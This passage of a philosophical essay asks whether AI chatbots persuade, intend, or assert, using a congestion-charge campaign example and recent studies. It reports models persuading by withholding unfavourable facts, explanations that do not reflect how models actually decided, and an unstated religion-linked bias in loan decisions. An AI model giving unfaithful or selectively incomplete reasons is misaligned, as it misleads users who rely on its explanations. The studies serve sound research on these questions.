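If "persuasion" refers only to the effect, it covers too much. The traffic engineers on the bus would have persuaded the resident, and so would the queue of cars. Requiring words could exclude the queue, but the engineers would still count. Their case differs from the campaign's in a way that matters to a voter, because the campaign chose the resident as a target and aimed at a particular result. Someone who wants to know whether the campaign treated her properly needs a word for what it did as well as for what happened to her.

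English uses "persuade" for both the effect and the act, which probably explains some of the disagreement over whether chatbots "really" persuade. A researcher who measures opinions before and after a conversation is measuring the effect, and can correctly report, without taking any view about the chatbot's mind, that it persuaded people. Mitchell and Douglas are defining the act, so their definition is compatible with the researcher's result.

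Austin's distinction also limits what dropping the requirement would achieve. Even if persuading is only an effect, the chatbot is supposed to produce it by arguing, which is something a speaker does in speaking. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no mind can object that it doesn't argue either, and only produces text that the resident reads as an argument. But the mathematician's proof suggests that such text can change a person's mind for good reasons.

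### Whether the chatbot has the intention

The second option is to say that the chatbot has intentions of its own. Philosophers who are willing to attribute beliefs to language models will find this natural. Interpretationists, for example, attribute intentions on the same grounds as beliefs. But to persuade someone rationally, a speaker must intend the listener to change her mind because she recognises certain reasons. A speaker with that intention would presumably pay attention to what the listener knows and wants, and have some grasp of which claims support which. Two groups of researchers have tested whether language models do this.

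In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied whether a persuader could plan using *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what people do in terms of mental states such as beliefs and desires. Such a persuader would find out what a listener knew and wanted, then choose what to tell her.

In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals, say proposal A. Each proposal affects three outcomes, which makes nine facts in all. In a game about AI policy, the outcomes are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts, while the listener is missing four and starts out preferring proposal C. If she learned everything, she would choose B. She will choose A only if she learns two particular missing facts and not the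 other two.

A persuader who reveals everything therefore loses, and guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, the probability of success is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right].$$

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts in $n$ draws. The bracket is the probability of drawing both helpful facts from the remaining seven. Six draws is the best choice, with a probability of about 0.22 × 0.34, or 7.5%.

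In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader had to ask or work it out. The persuaders were people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first experiment the listener was a simple program that always chose the best proposal for its assigned preferences, given what it had learned. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything. In the second experiment, people played the listener with assigned preferences, and in the third they used their own. The persuaders succeeded in the following shares of games:

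| Listener | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against the program. It asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). When people playing assigned roles replaced the program, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game in the hidden condition and still succeeded about half the time.

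The results for human listeners are less reliable than those for the program. In the hidden condition, o3's lead over human persuaders was not statistically significant in either experiment. The team also excluded more than half of the games with human listeners, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match the recorded preferences. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

o3 succeeded partly because people were more helpful than the program. A listener who asks which plan is best for the environment, for example, has told the persuader what she wants. But this can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the same conversations that role-playing listeners had in the hidden condition, and o3 would have won only 2% of those games. The listeners almost never chose worse than the program would have, so they weren't simply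 making mistakes. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas people may have been happy to go along with the persuader.

o3's failure in the hidden condition doesn't show that it had no intention of persuading anyone, since a poor chess player still intends to win. In the revealed condition, o3 had to state the two helpful facts and withhold the two harmful ones to succeed against the program. It did so in most games, as would someone who intended to change the program's choice. Moore and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the failure in the hidden condition, including difficulty planning several steps ahead and keeping track of what it had learned. Newer models may do better, but a better score wouldn't prove that they had intentions either.

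The task also requires more than the definition does. The dead author could intend to persuade the resident without ever asking what she knew or wanted. The human persuaders in the experiments certainly had intentions, but they did little careful planning around the listener's state of mind when the listener was another person. So the experiments with people mainly show that persuading someone need not involve such planning.

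De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, examined the other ability, recognising what counts as a reason. They collected 51 debates. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which followed a rulebook of permitted moves such as asserting, questioning, challenging and withdrawing a claim. In ten, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT, and in the other 13 both debaters were models. Afterwards, 11% of the people who debated the model with the rulebook said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ChatGPT. It is hard to see how ten debates could produce a figure of 3%, so the comparison deserves little weight.

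They then turned the debates into audio, with similar voices for both sides, and played them to three groups of five listeners. The group that didn't know about the AI reported changing position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the group that knew an AI was involved but not which side it was on, and 35% for the group that knew which debaters were AI. The groups were tiny, but the debates evidently had some effect on listeners.

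To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan gave the transcripts to four other models and five professional annotators, and asked them to judge whether each argument contained reasons, whether those reasons were relevant and consistent, and how strong the argument was. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models often found no supporting reasons where the annotators found some. The models were also less consistent, naming the side with the higher total score as the winner only 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

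De Wynter and Yuan's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that an agent can argue successfully without understanding what it is talking about, because the models that marked the debates were not the models that debated. Even if they had been, marking an argument and making one are different skills, and plenty of people who argue well would be poor annotators. The results give some reason to doubt that the marking models recognised reasons as reasons, which is part of what the clause on intention requires.

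One detail of the set-up supports the opposite view. Before each reply, the debater with the rulebook wrote down its interpretation of its opponent's position and strategy, then its own position and strategy. De Wynter and Yuan fed these notes back to it on later turns. A written plan that shapes the next reply functions partly as an intention does in a person. A sceptic can say that the plan is only more text, while an interpretationist will ask how well it predicts what the debater does next. Neither study settles that disagreement, so anyone who takes the second option must rely more on a theory of intention than on these experiments.

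### The deployer as the persuader

The third option avoids this problem. McKenna adapts Mitchell and Douglas's definition so that A is the deployer, who uses the technology to give people reasons and intends those reasons to change their attitudes. On this definition, AI is a tool that people use to persuade, like radio and television.

At first, this seems to fit the resident's case well. The campaign chose the conclusion and wanted people like her to accept it. The campaign doesn't need to believe the conclusion itself, because McKenna's discussion covers both deployers who endorse the view they promote and those who only want their audience to endorse it. A consultancy with no opinion about roads could rationally persuade her on a client's behalf.

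But the campaign never saw most of the arguments. The dead author wrote every sentence of his book and meant each argument in it as a reason, whereas nobody at the campaign wrote or read the message telling the resident that drivers pay nothing for the delays they cause. McKenna suggests that in such cases the deployer can intend people to change their minds on the basis of *some* reasons that the technology provides, without knowing which ones.

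Whether the campaign had even this general intention depends on what it asked for. Suppose it had told the chatbot to give accurate reasons that bear on each voter's situation, and had read enough test conversations to expect that it would. Then the campaign did intend the resident to change her mind because of reasons. If it had instead written "get a yes, whatever works", the chatbot might have sent her exactly the same polite messages, but the campaign would have been just as satisfied if the chatbot had frightened her with ambulances. It would have intended her to vote yes, but not in any particular way. On the adapted definition, the first conversation is rational persuasion and the second is not a clear case of it, although the resident read the same words in both. This distinction is odd when judging her change of mind, but makes sense when judging the campaign.

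Sometimes the deployer doesn't choose the conclusion either. In de Wynter and Yuan's human debates, the participants picked the topics, which ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK. The researchers had told the model that had the rulebook to work out what the participant thought and argue the opposite, so they couldn't have known in advance which opinions it would argue for. But they did choose the rule that determined its side, and McKenna's suggestion can cover this case too, since a deployer can intend people to adopt *an* attitude without knowing which one.

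The suggestion works less well for ordinary chatbots. Suppose there is no campaign, and the resident asks a general-purpose assistant whether the congestion charge is a good idea. It gives her the same argument about road space, and she decides to vote yes. The company that developed it wanted it to give useful answers, but didn't intend her to adopt any particular attitude, or even to change the one she had. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that systems nobody explicitly designed to persuade may do so in practice.

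Unless the assistant has intentions of its own, her case then resembles the mathematician's. She looked for an answer, found reasons and changed her mind, and nobody persuaded her in Mitchell and Douglas's sense. But the mathematician's program would have printed any counterexample it found, whereas an assistant may be biased towards one side for reasons unrelated to the merits of the charge. If it moves thousands of people in the same direction, the developer can say at first that it never meant to influence the vote. Once the developer knows about the bias and leaves the model unchanged, the effect is no longer an accident, even if nobody set out to produce it.

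## Reasons a listener can check without trusting the source

The mathematician who let her computer search overnight for a proof didn't have to trust the program, because she could check the proof. If the chatbot's argument about road space is enough like a proof, the resident can also change her mind for good reasons without knowing what the chatbot believes or who is paying for it. In steps, the case for accepting arguments from machines is this:

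1. Whether premises support a conclusion depends on what the premises and the conclusion are, not on who states them.
2. A listener can sometimes judge for herself how likely the premises are, and see for herself that the conclusion follows.
3. When she does both, her grounds for the conclusion are the premises and the inference. The source's word is not among them.
4. So her grounds are as good as they would be if she had heard the argument from a sincere expert, or thought of it alone.
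5. So she can reasonably accept the conclusion, as confidently as those grounds allow, even if the source believes nothing.

Step 1 is hard to deny. If the delay that each extra car causes is a reason for the charge when a transport economist mentions it, it is still a reason when a chatbot does. The resident might never have thought of the point without the chatbot, just as a homeowner might not notice a leak in her roof until a friend points it out. Once the homeowner has seen the water, she no longer depends on her friend's word.

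The case is also modest. Step 2 is only the claim that a listener can *sometimes* check, and step 5 limits her confidence to what her grounds support. Logicians have worked out how much confidence those grounds allow.

### How much doubt an argument passes on

An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. People are rarely certain of their premises, so they need to know how much of their doubt carries over to the conclusion. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, treats a person's confidence in a claim as a probability $p$ and defines the claim's uncertainty as $u = 1 - p$. If the premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ validly lead to the conclusion $C$, then

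$$u(C) \le u(A_1) + \dots + u(A_n).$$

Edgington explains the result with a matchbox one unit long and two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise inside it. The matches add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If each length is the probability of a premise, the overlap is the probability that both are true. So doubts of 0.1 and 0.2 about the two premises leave a doubt of at most 0.3 about the pair. With more premises, the maximum doubt is still the sum of the individual doubts. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all the premises are, so it can't be less probable than the premises taken together.

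Suppose the resident boils the chatbot's case down to three premises and decides how confident she is in each:

| Premise | Kind | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge would make the road into the centre clearly faster at eight | Empirical | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A clearly faster road is worth what the charge would cost people | Value judgement | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A charge that brings something worth what it costs people leaves the city better off | Logical | 0.95 | 0.05 |

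Her doubts add up to 0.35, so she should be at least 0.65 confident in the conclusion that the charge would leave the city better off.

Traffic counts and experience elsewhere are evidence for or against the empirical premise. The logical premise is close to true by definition. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so her remaining doubt has to be about whether the premise is a logical truth. For example, "what it costs people" might mean only the fee in one premise, and the fee plus longer detours in another. If she became sure that the phrase means the same thing in both, her doubt about the logical premise would disappear and the minimum would rise to 0.7.

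Only she can settle the value judgement, because it depends on how much a quieter morning is worth to her and how much she minds that a cleaner would pay the same fee as a surgeon. The chatbot can give her figures for the time she would save and the amount she would pay. Some philosophers deny that value judgements are true or false. On their view, her 0.9 is better understood as her confidence that she would stand by the judgement after thinking about it.

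The figure of 0.65 is a minimum. The result in Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* holds whether or not the doubts are independent. If they were independent, the probability that all three premises are true would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The conclusion could also be true for another reason, such as the revenue paying for better buses. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the premises' probabilities alone can't guarantee a higher minimum when the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them.

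By the same rule, if the resident is still only 0.4 confident that the city would be better off, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 0.6, so she doubts something she said she accepted. She can raise her confidence in the conclusion or lower it in a premise, but the argument's validity doesn't determine which she should do.

Long arguments are weaker than they look if they need every step. If an argument needs twenty premises, each with a probability of 0.95, the guaranteed minimum probability of its conclusion is zero. Adams and Levine point out that everyday reasoning often avoids this through redundancy. If 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone survey that they are Democrats, it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, because one wrong answer could make that false. A much safer conclusion is that at least 600 are, which doesn't depend on any single answer. The dozens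 of factual claims in an AI conversation could be redundant or all necessary. If the chatbot offers six separate reasons to expect less traffic, the resident can drop the ones she doubts, but if each claim depends on the one before, the argument needs them all.

The rule applies only to valid arguments. In Edgington's example of a tennis tournament, you can be 90% confident that Mary will beat John and 80% confident that John will beat Sue, and still have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue. The chatbot's argument from a similar city has the same gap. Even if traffic fell there and the two cities are alike, nothing follows about traffic here until the resident adds a premise such as "what happened there would happen here" and decides how far she believes it.

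### Whether a machine's arguments make a change of mind irrational

McKenna's *Sophistry on steroids?* discusses an opposing view, the Rationality Argument, which in its simple version holds that it is irrational to change your mind because of persuasive AI. McKenna replies with the example of a chatbot that gives good arguments for lower taxes, especially on the very rich. Someone talks with it, thinks about the arguments and becomes much less confident that the rich should pay more. She has responded to new evidence, namely arguments she hadn't considered, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational, whatever the truth about taxes.

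The reply works if she can weigh the arguments for herself. A stronger version of the Rationality Argument concerns arguments she can't weigh. Suppose the chatbot cites data on how a tax cut would affect growth. If she can't evaluate the data, she has to judge whether the source cites figures accurately and uses them without prejudging the question. Some philosophers think this kind of credibility depends on relationships between people, which would make it hard to extend to a machine.

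McKenna answers that other accounts of trust can apply to AI, and that we have no general reason to trust AI less than people. AI systems make things up and inherit errors from their training, but people also lie, make mistakes and obscure the facts. McKenna thinks the stronger version fails too, unless AI is typically much less reliable than people.

This shows that coming from a machine doesn't by itself disqualify a claim. It is less helpful to the resident, who has to decide whether to trust one chatbot working for one campaign. McKenna sets aside deployers with bad intentions, but even an honest campaign will choose figures that suit its side. If the resident would be wary of a figure from the campaign's human canvasser, she should be equally wary of it from the chatbot. The chatbot's credibility matters only for the premises she accepts on trust, so the argument about road space is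 as strong as before.

A more cautious version claims only that changing your mind because of AI is *less* rational than changing it some other way. McKenna asks what the alternative is. A well-informed and trustworthy friend would be a better guide than a chatbot to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya, but an ill-informed friend would be a worse one. Few people have an expert friend for every subject. Thinking the matter through alone might produce better understanding, but for McKenna, rationality depends on how well people respond to reasons, not on where they found them.

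*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises a broader objection, which applies even to arguments that a listener has checked. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and finds it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. It contends that if their arguments were everywhere, we would have less justification for any belief we formed through argument. The mechanism is *undercutting defeat*, in which new information removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who learns that her thermometer is broken can no longer rely on its warm reading, but she hasn't learned that the room is cold.

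In the resident's case, the objection is about step 2. Her examination gives her evidence that an argument is good only if bad arguments usually seem worse than good ones after she has examined them. A system that could make bad arguments still seem good to her at that point would make the examination nearly worthless.

This objection is more serious for some kinds of check than for others. The mathematician could run a separate program to verify each line of her proof, and persuasive wording would not get a false step past it. The resident has no such program, but she can reduce fifteen minutes of conversation to three short premises, which leaves fewer places where persuasive wording could hide a mistake. The objection is therefore strongest against arguments she can only judge as a whole.

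### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Even when a machine's reasons are good, they may not be what led it to its answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. The campaign's chatbot is a simple case, because its instructions fixed its side before it gave any reasons. It is much harder to know whether an explanation is faithful when it comes from a general-purpose assistant that nobody has told which side to take.

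Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave each model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked it to answer and explain. Then they took a similar case that differed in one or two details and asked five other models to predict the first model's answer to it, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. They scored the explanations by the share of the possible improvement that they delivered:

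$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanations would have delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried information about how they decided but left most of the prediction errors uncorrected. All five predictors got the answer wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average score was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

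In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so some inconsistencies will be due to chance, but a check on two models suggested that chance accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

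Someone who reads GPT-5.2's first explanation can still consider whether a driver should avoid intervening when the same number of people will die either way. GPT-5.2's failure to follow this principle doesn't count against the principle, just as a doctor's smoking doesn't count against her advice about tobacco. But the reader can't reasonably argue that a very capable system considered the dilemma, was guided by this principle and is therefore probably right. That argument relies on the system's judgement, so it works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the principle really did guide that judgement.

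Researchers disagree about how much a model can know of its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, which makes genuine introspection unlikely. Mayne and colleagues found some evidence of self-knowledge. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The advantage was small, and they measured it when the models had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, unlike a chatbot that a campaign has told to win votes.

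Checking whether a stated reason is true can be much easier than checking whether it affected the decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to answer a question by choosing among short profiles, and to identify what was missing from a profile they had rejected. For example, the stated reason for rejecting a film might be that its profile didn't mention the director's death. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile, as anyone could check by reading it.

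To test whether the complaints affected the models' choices, Rastogi had to add the missing fact to the profile, ask again, and compare the result with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In one run with three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. In a run with three other models, and in another with more profiles to choose from, the difference was not statistically significant.

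Some reasons are true but carry a hidden judgement about how much they matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application because the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The effect is small, and the test sentences, which another model wrote, may have altered more than religion.

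A loan officer who read only the rejection could confirm the debt ratio from the file. She could also identify the unstated premise, that a ratio this high should lead to rejection, and compare it with the bank's policy. But if she assumed that the system had weighed everything and found the debts too high, she would be trusting a process that reached a different result for another applicant with the same debts.

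### What the listener's own check can miss

The resident's confidence of 0.8 that the road would be faster doesn't depend on trusting the chatbot if it came from her own knowledge of the road and her neighbours' habits. But if it came mostly from the chatbot's claim that traffic fell by a fifth in a similar city, she is relying on the chatbot, and step 3 doesn't apply to that premise. If she would have been only 0.5 confident without that claim, the guaranteed minimum for the conclusion would fall from 0.65 to 0.35.

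She can also misjudge whether a conclusion follows. Suppose the chatbot writes that if charges work, traffic falls in cities that have them; that traffic fell in one such city; and that charges therefore work. Many readers would accept this argument, but it is invalid, because traffic might have fallen because a large employer moved away. The rule about uncertainty relies on her judgment that the argument is valid, so it can't correct her. A source may also induce such errors deliberately. *Persuasion technology through mechanical sophistry* (2008) proposed machines that would persuade people with "illusory arguments", which exploit common errors in human reasoning.

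She also can't check an objection that nobody has mentioned. If the argument is valid, a good objection must lower her confidence in one of the premises, so she at least knows where to look. For example, drivers avoiding the charge might fill the side streets around a school. The main road would still be as fast as promised, but the result would be less clearly worth the cost. If her confidence in the value judgement dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the minimum confidence she should have in the conclusion would fall from 0.65 to 0.25. She might think of the side streets herself, but a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge is unlikely to mention them.

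## Claims a listener must take on the machine's word

The resident can check for herself whether the road into the centre is full at eight, but not whether a charge cut traffic by a fifth in another city. If she traced the figure to that city's transport department, she would still be trusting the department, which in turn trusted whoever maintained its roadside counters.

Most of what anyone knows about distant places, history or medicine comes from other people's testimony, so a listener can't sensibly refuse all of it. Philosophers disagree about what makes testimony reasonable to accept, and on some accounts a source without beliefs can't give testimony.

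### What the speaker has to contribute

On the *transmission view*, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to listener, so a speaker can pass on only what she knows. Someone who knows that traffic fell by a fifth can tell the resident, who then knows it too. Since knowing something involves believing it, the speaker has to believe what she says. A persuader without beliefs therefore can't give the resident knowledge of the figure, even if the figure is right.

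In her book *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged this view with a story about a schoolteacher. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds and is a devout creationist. She admits that the scientific evidence strongly favours evolution and that she rejects evolution on faith. But she doesn't think she should impose her faith on her pupils, and she considers it her duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children don't know that she doesn't believe this herself, and they believe it because she said it.

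The children seem to know where modern humans came from, and if they do, they learned it from Stella, who didn't know it herself. Lackey concludes that the statement must be reliable but the speaker need not believe it. Stella's statement is reliable because she would not have made it if the books had contradicted it. Lackey also requires the listener to have some positive reason to accept the statement and no unanswered reason to doubt it.

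On this account, the resident could learn the figure from a source that believes nothing, if its statements were reliable enough. But knowing who pays for the chatbot gives her a reason for doubt that Stella's pupils didn't have.

A defender of the transmission view can reply that the knowledge came from the biologists who wrote the library books, and that Stella only passed it on. Similarly, if the chatbot copied its figure from a page that goes back to someone who counted cars, the resident could be at the end of such a chain. But the chatbot could also have produced the same words because such sentences often contain a figure, in which case there is no chain and a correct figure would be luck.

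Stella's case is also less extreme than that of a persuader with no beliefs. She doesn't believe her sentence about *Homo erectus*, but she believes that it matches her notes and that the books are sound. Like the barrister, she relies on many beliefs to do her job well. Her case shows that a speaker needn't believe the particular thing she says. It leaves open whether something with no beliefs at all could be as reliable, which depends on how it works.

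Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), and Edward Hinchman, in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005), defend an *assurance view*. Suppose a human canvasser leaves his notebook on a bus and a resident reads in it that traffic fell by a fifth. She has evidence of what he believes, but he gives her his word only if he tells her so himself. Moran argues that a speaker who tells someone something freely takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is part of the listener's reason to believe him. Hinchman describes telling as inviting the listener to trust the speaker. If the canvasser tells the resident the figure and it turns out to be false, she can complain that he let her down, a complaint she couldn't make against a faulty traffic counter.

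A speaker can give an assurance without believing it. A liar does this, and his listener can hold him to it because he gave his word. But the speaker must be able to intend to give his word and to answer for it afterwards, and it is hard to see how something without beliefs could do either. So an indifferent persuader might be able to give the resident an assurance about traffic, but a persuader without beliefs could only produce a sentence that looks like one.

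The assurance view explains what a speaker owes his listener better than it explains how far she should believe him. A canvasser who gets most of his figures wrong still gives his word each time, and the resident would be foolish to accept it. She needs to know how reliable the source is to decide what to believe. Whether anyone gave her an assurance matters when she decides whom to blame for a false figure, and philosophers who study machine assertion have been arguing about roughly that question.

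### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

To *assert* a claim is to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) describe a dilemma about whether chatbots make assertions. Anyone who denies it should explain why chatbots seem to make them, while those who accept it have serious objections to answer.

They give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously:

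- *Function*: people use chatbots partly because the output is informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for.
- *Different modes*: a false sentence in a short story bothers nobody, but people complain when a chatbot "hallucinates" a fact. The complaint makes sense only if chatbots present some of their output as true.
- *Behaviour*: when someone challenges a claim, a chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or take it back, as a person would.

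The objections to counting a machine's claims as assertions are that assertion requires understanding what one says, having attitudes such as belief and intention, keeping track of what the listener thinks, and being subject to the norms of the practice. In 1973 Bernard Williams defended the requirement that a speaker be *able* to say either what she believes or something else. This is more plausible than the older view that she must believe whatever she asserts, which would imply that lies aren't assertions. A persuader that has beliefs but is indifferent to the truth could meet Williams's condition, but one without beliefs couldn't.

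Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely on norms instead. They propose that an asserter's output must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that its job is to tell people how things are, and that the agents the asserter deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the job of its output is to continue text plausibly. A model further trained for correctness may meet that requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that nobody can sanction even this model.

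Williams and Bayne describe the sanction as a loss of credibility. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and the loss must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots they can rely on. Some chatbots may count as sensitive to this, since human ratings shape their answers during training. But losing credibility can't be bad for something that has no interests.

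Butlin and Viebahn use an imaginary thermometer to illustrate why interests matter. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Although people track its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, it would be odd to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is warm, or that anyone has punished it.

Butlin and Viebahn require only that a sanction be possible, so their condition does not exclude people who happen to have nothing to lose. A tourist on his last day in town can give wrong directions without any effect on his reputation, but he still asserts that the station is on the left, because he has interests that a loss of credibility could harm in other circumstances. If a chatbot turned out to care about something, their verdict on it would change. They have identified a condition that present chatbots probably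 fail, but they have not shown that no machine could ever make an assertion.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar verdict by asking what people owe chatbots. The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity and runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect* for her partner: she takes the partner's goal in the conversation properly into account and acts accordingly.
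2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't assert anything.

Most of the argument is for the second step. Almotahari argues that someone who receives respect in a joint activity that depends on cooperation ought to return it, because otherwise she is taking advantage of the other person. The resident would owe a canvasser an explanation if she walked away in the middle of his sentence, but she owes the chatbot nothing if she closes the chat while it is still replying. Almotahari infers that the chatbot did not respect her, since otherwise she would have owed it respect in return.

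That inference is the weak point. Almotahari suggests that people owe chatbots no respect because chatbots can't suffer the harm of being slighted. But a chatbot that can't be hurt might still take a user's goal into account, adapting every reply to what the resident wanted to find out while losing nothing when she left. Almotahari answers that this wouldn't be the same kind of thing as respect, since it wouldn't oblige anyone to return it. That answer won't persuade someone who doubts that respect always creates this obligation, and Almotahari already makes an exception for conversations with very young children.

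Even if the argument succeeds, the resident may still be able to learn the figure from the chatbot. Almotahari accepts the objection that a reliable enough source could pass on knowledge without any respect for its listener. The chatbot might then be an *indicator*, like an accurate clock, rather than an *informant*, who tells people things. Almotahari adds that the signals some animals give one another may be a better comparison than the clock.

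Tiehen (2026) argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't assert anything because they don't understand causation. On this view, a speaker who asserts something must intend to change what a listener believes, so she must understand beliefs as states with causes and effects. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen holds that a system can't learn about causes from correlations alone. In Murcia, Spain, for example, rain was more likely in the month after the church had prayed for it, because droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. Records of prayer and rain alone couldn't show that praying didn't work. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view of language models is controversial. One reason to doubt it is that they learn from text, which contains explanations and reports of experiments as well as correlations.

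### Playing along, and halfway cases

Perhaps a chatbot asserts things only as a character in a play does. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts the standard arguments that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, since nobody intended to communicate anything with it. Users treat it as meaningful by playing along with a fiction in which someone is speaking to them.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He thought such programs could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that a woman who really believed she had met a new form of intelligent life would have worried about other things, such as whether it was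 all right to switch the computer off at night. More likely, she was like someone who cries at the theatre, and wanted privacy.

People can learn facts from a game of make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot, and learns where the town is. A pocket calculator doesn't mean anything by the marks on its screen, but people who read them as numbers get the right answer, because the marks reliably match the results of sums. People can't learn from a Ouija board this way, because its messages don't reliably match the facts. Similarly, the resident can learn about traffic from the fictional speaker in her messages only if the machinery behind that speaker is reliable about traffic.

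Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator too small, as if a chatbot were only a more convincing prop. They suggest treating chatbots as *proto-asserters*, and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may not fully understand the word, has little idea of what her listener knows, and can hardly worry about her credibility. It seems wrong to say either that she has asserted that she went to the zoo or that she has done nothing of the kind. Williams and Bayne think the abilities behind assertion come in degrees, and that chatbots have some of them in part.

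This seems the most sensible description of chatbots in general, since it doesn't require every feature of assertion to be either present or absent. It deals less well with responsibility. When a toddler says something false, nobody minds much, and an adult nearby can usually correct it. But the resident may base her vote on the figure, so she has good reason to ask who is responsible for it.

### Who answers for the figure

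The campaign is the obvious candidate for who is responsible for the chatbot's claim. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request she makes to the shopkeeper. On this model, the campaign asserts through the chatbot that traffic fell by a fifth, and whether the chatbot has beliefs hardly matters.

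Williams and Bayne doubt that this covers chatbots in general, because a general-purpose assistant usually doesn't speak on anyone's behalf. The campaign's chatbot does, much like a system that a police department uses to issue traffic fines and whose output it has implicitly endorsed. But they also report a difficulty that Butlin and Viebahn raised. Some people who speak for others only read out a script, so the assertion belongs entirely to whoever they represent. Others, such as press secretaries, can choose their own words. A press secretary makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, so she needs all the abilities of an ordinary asserter.

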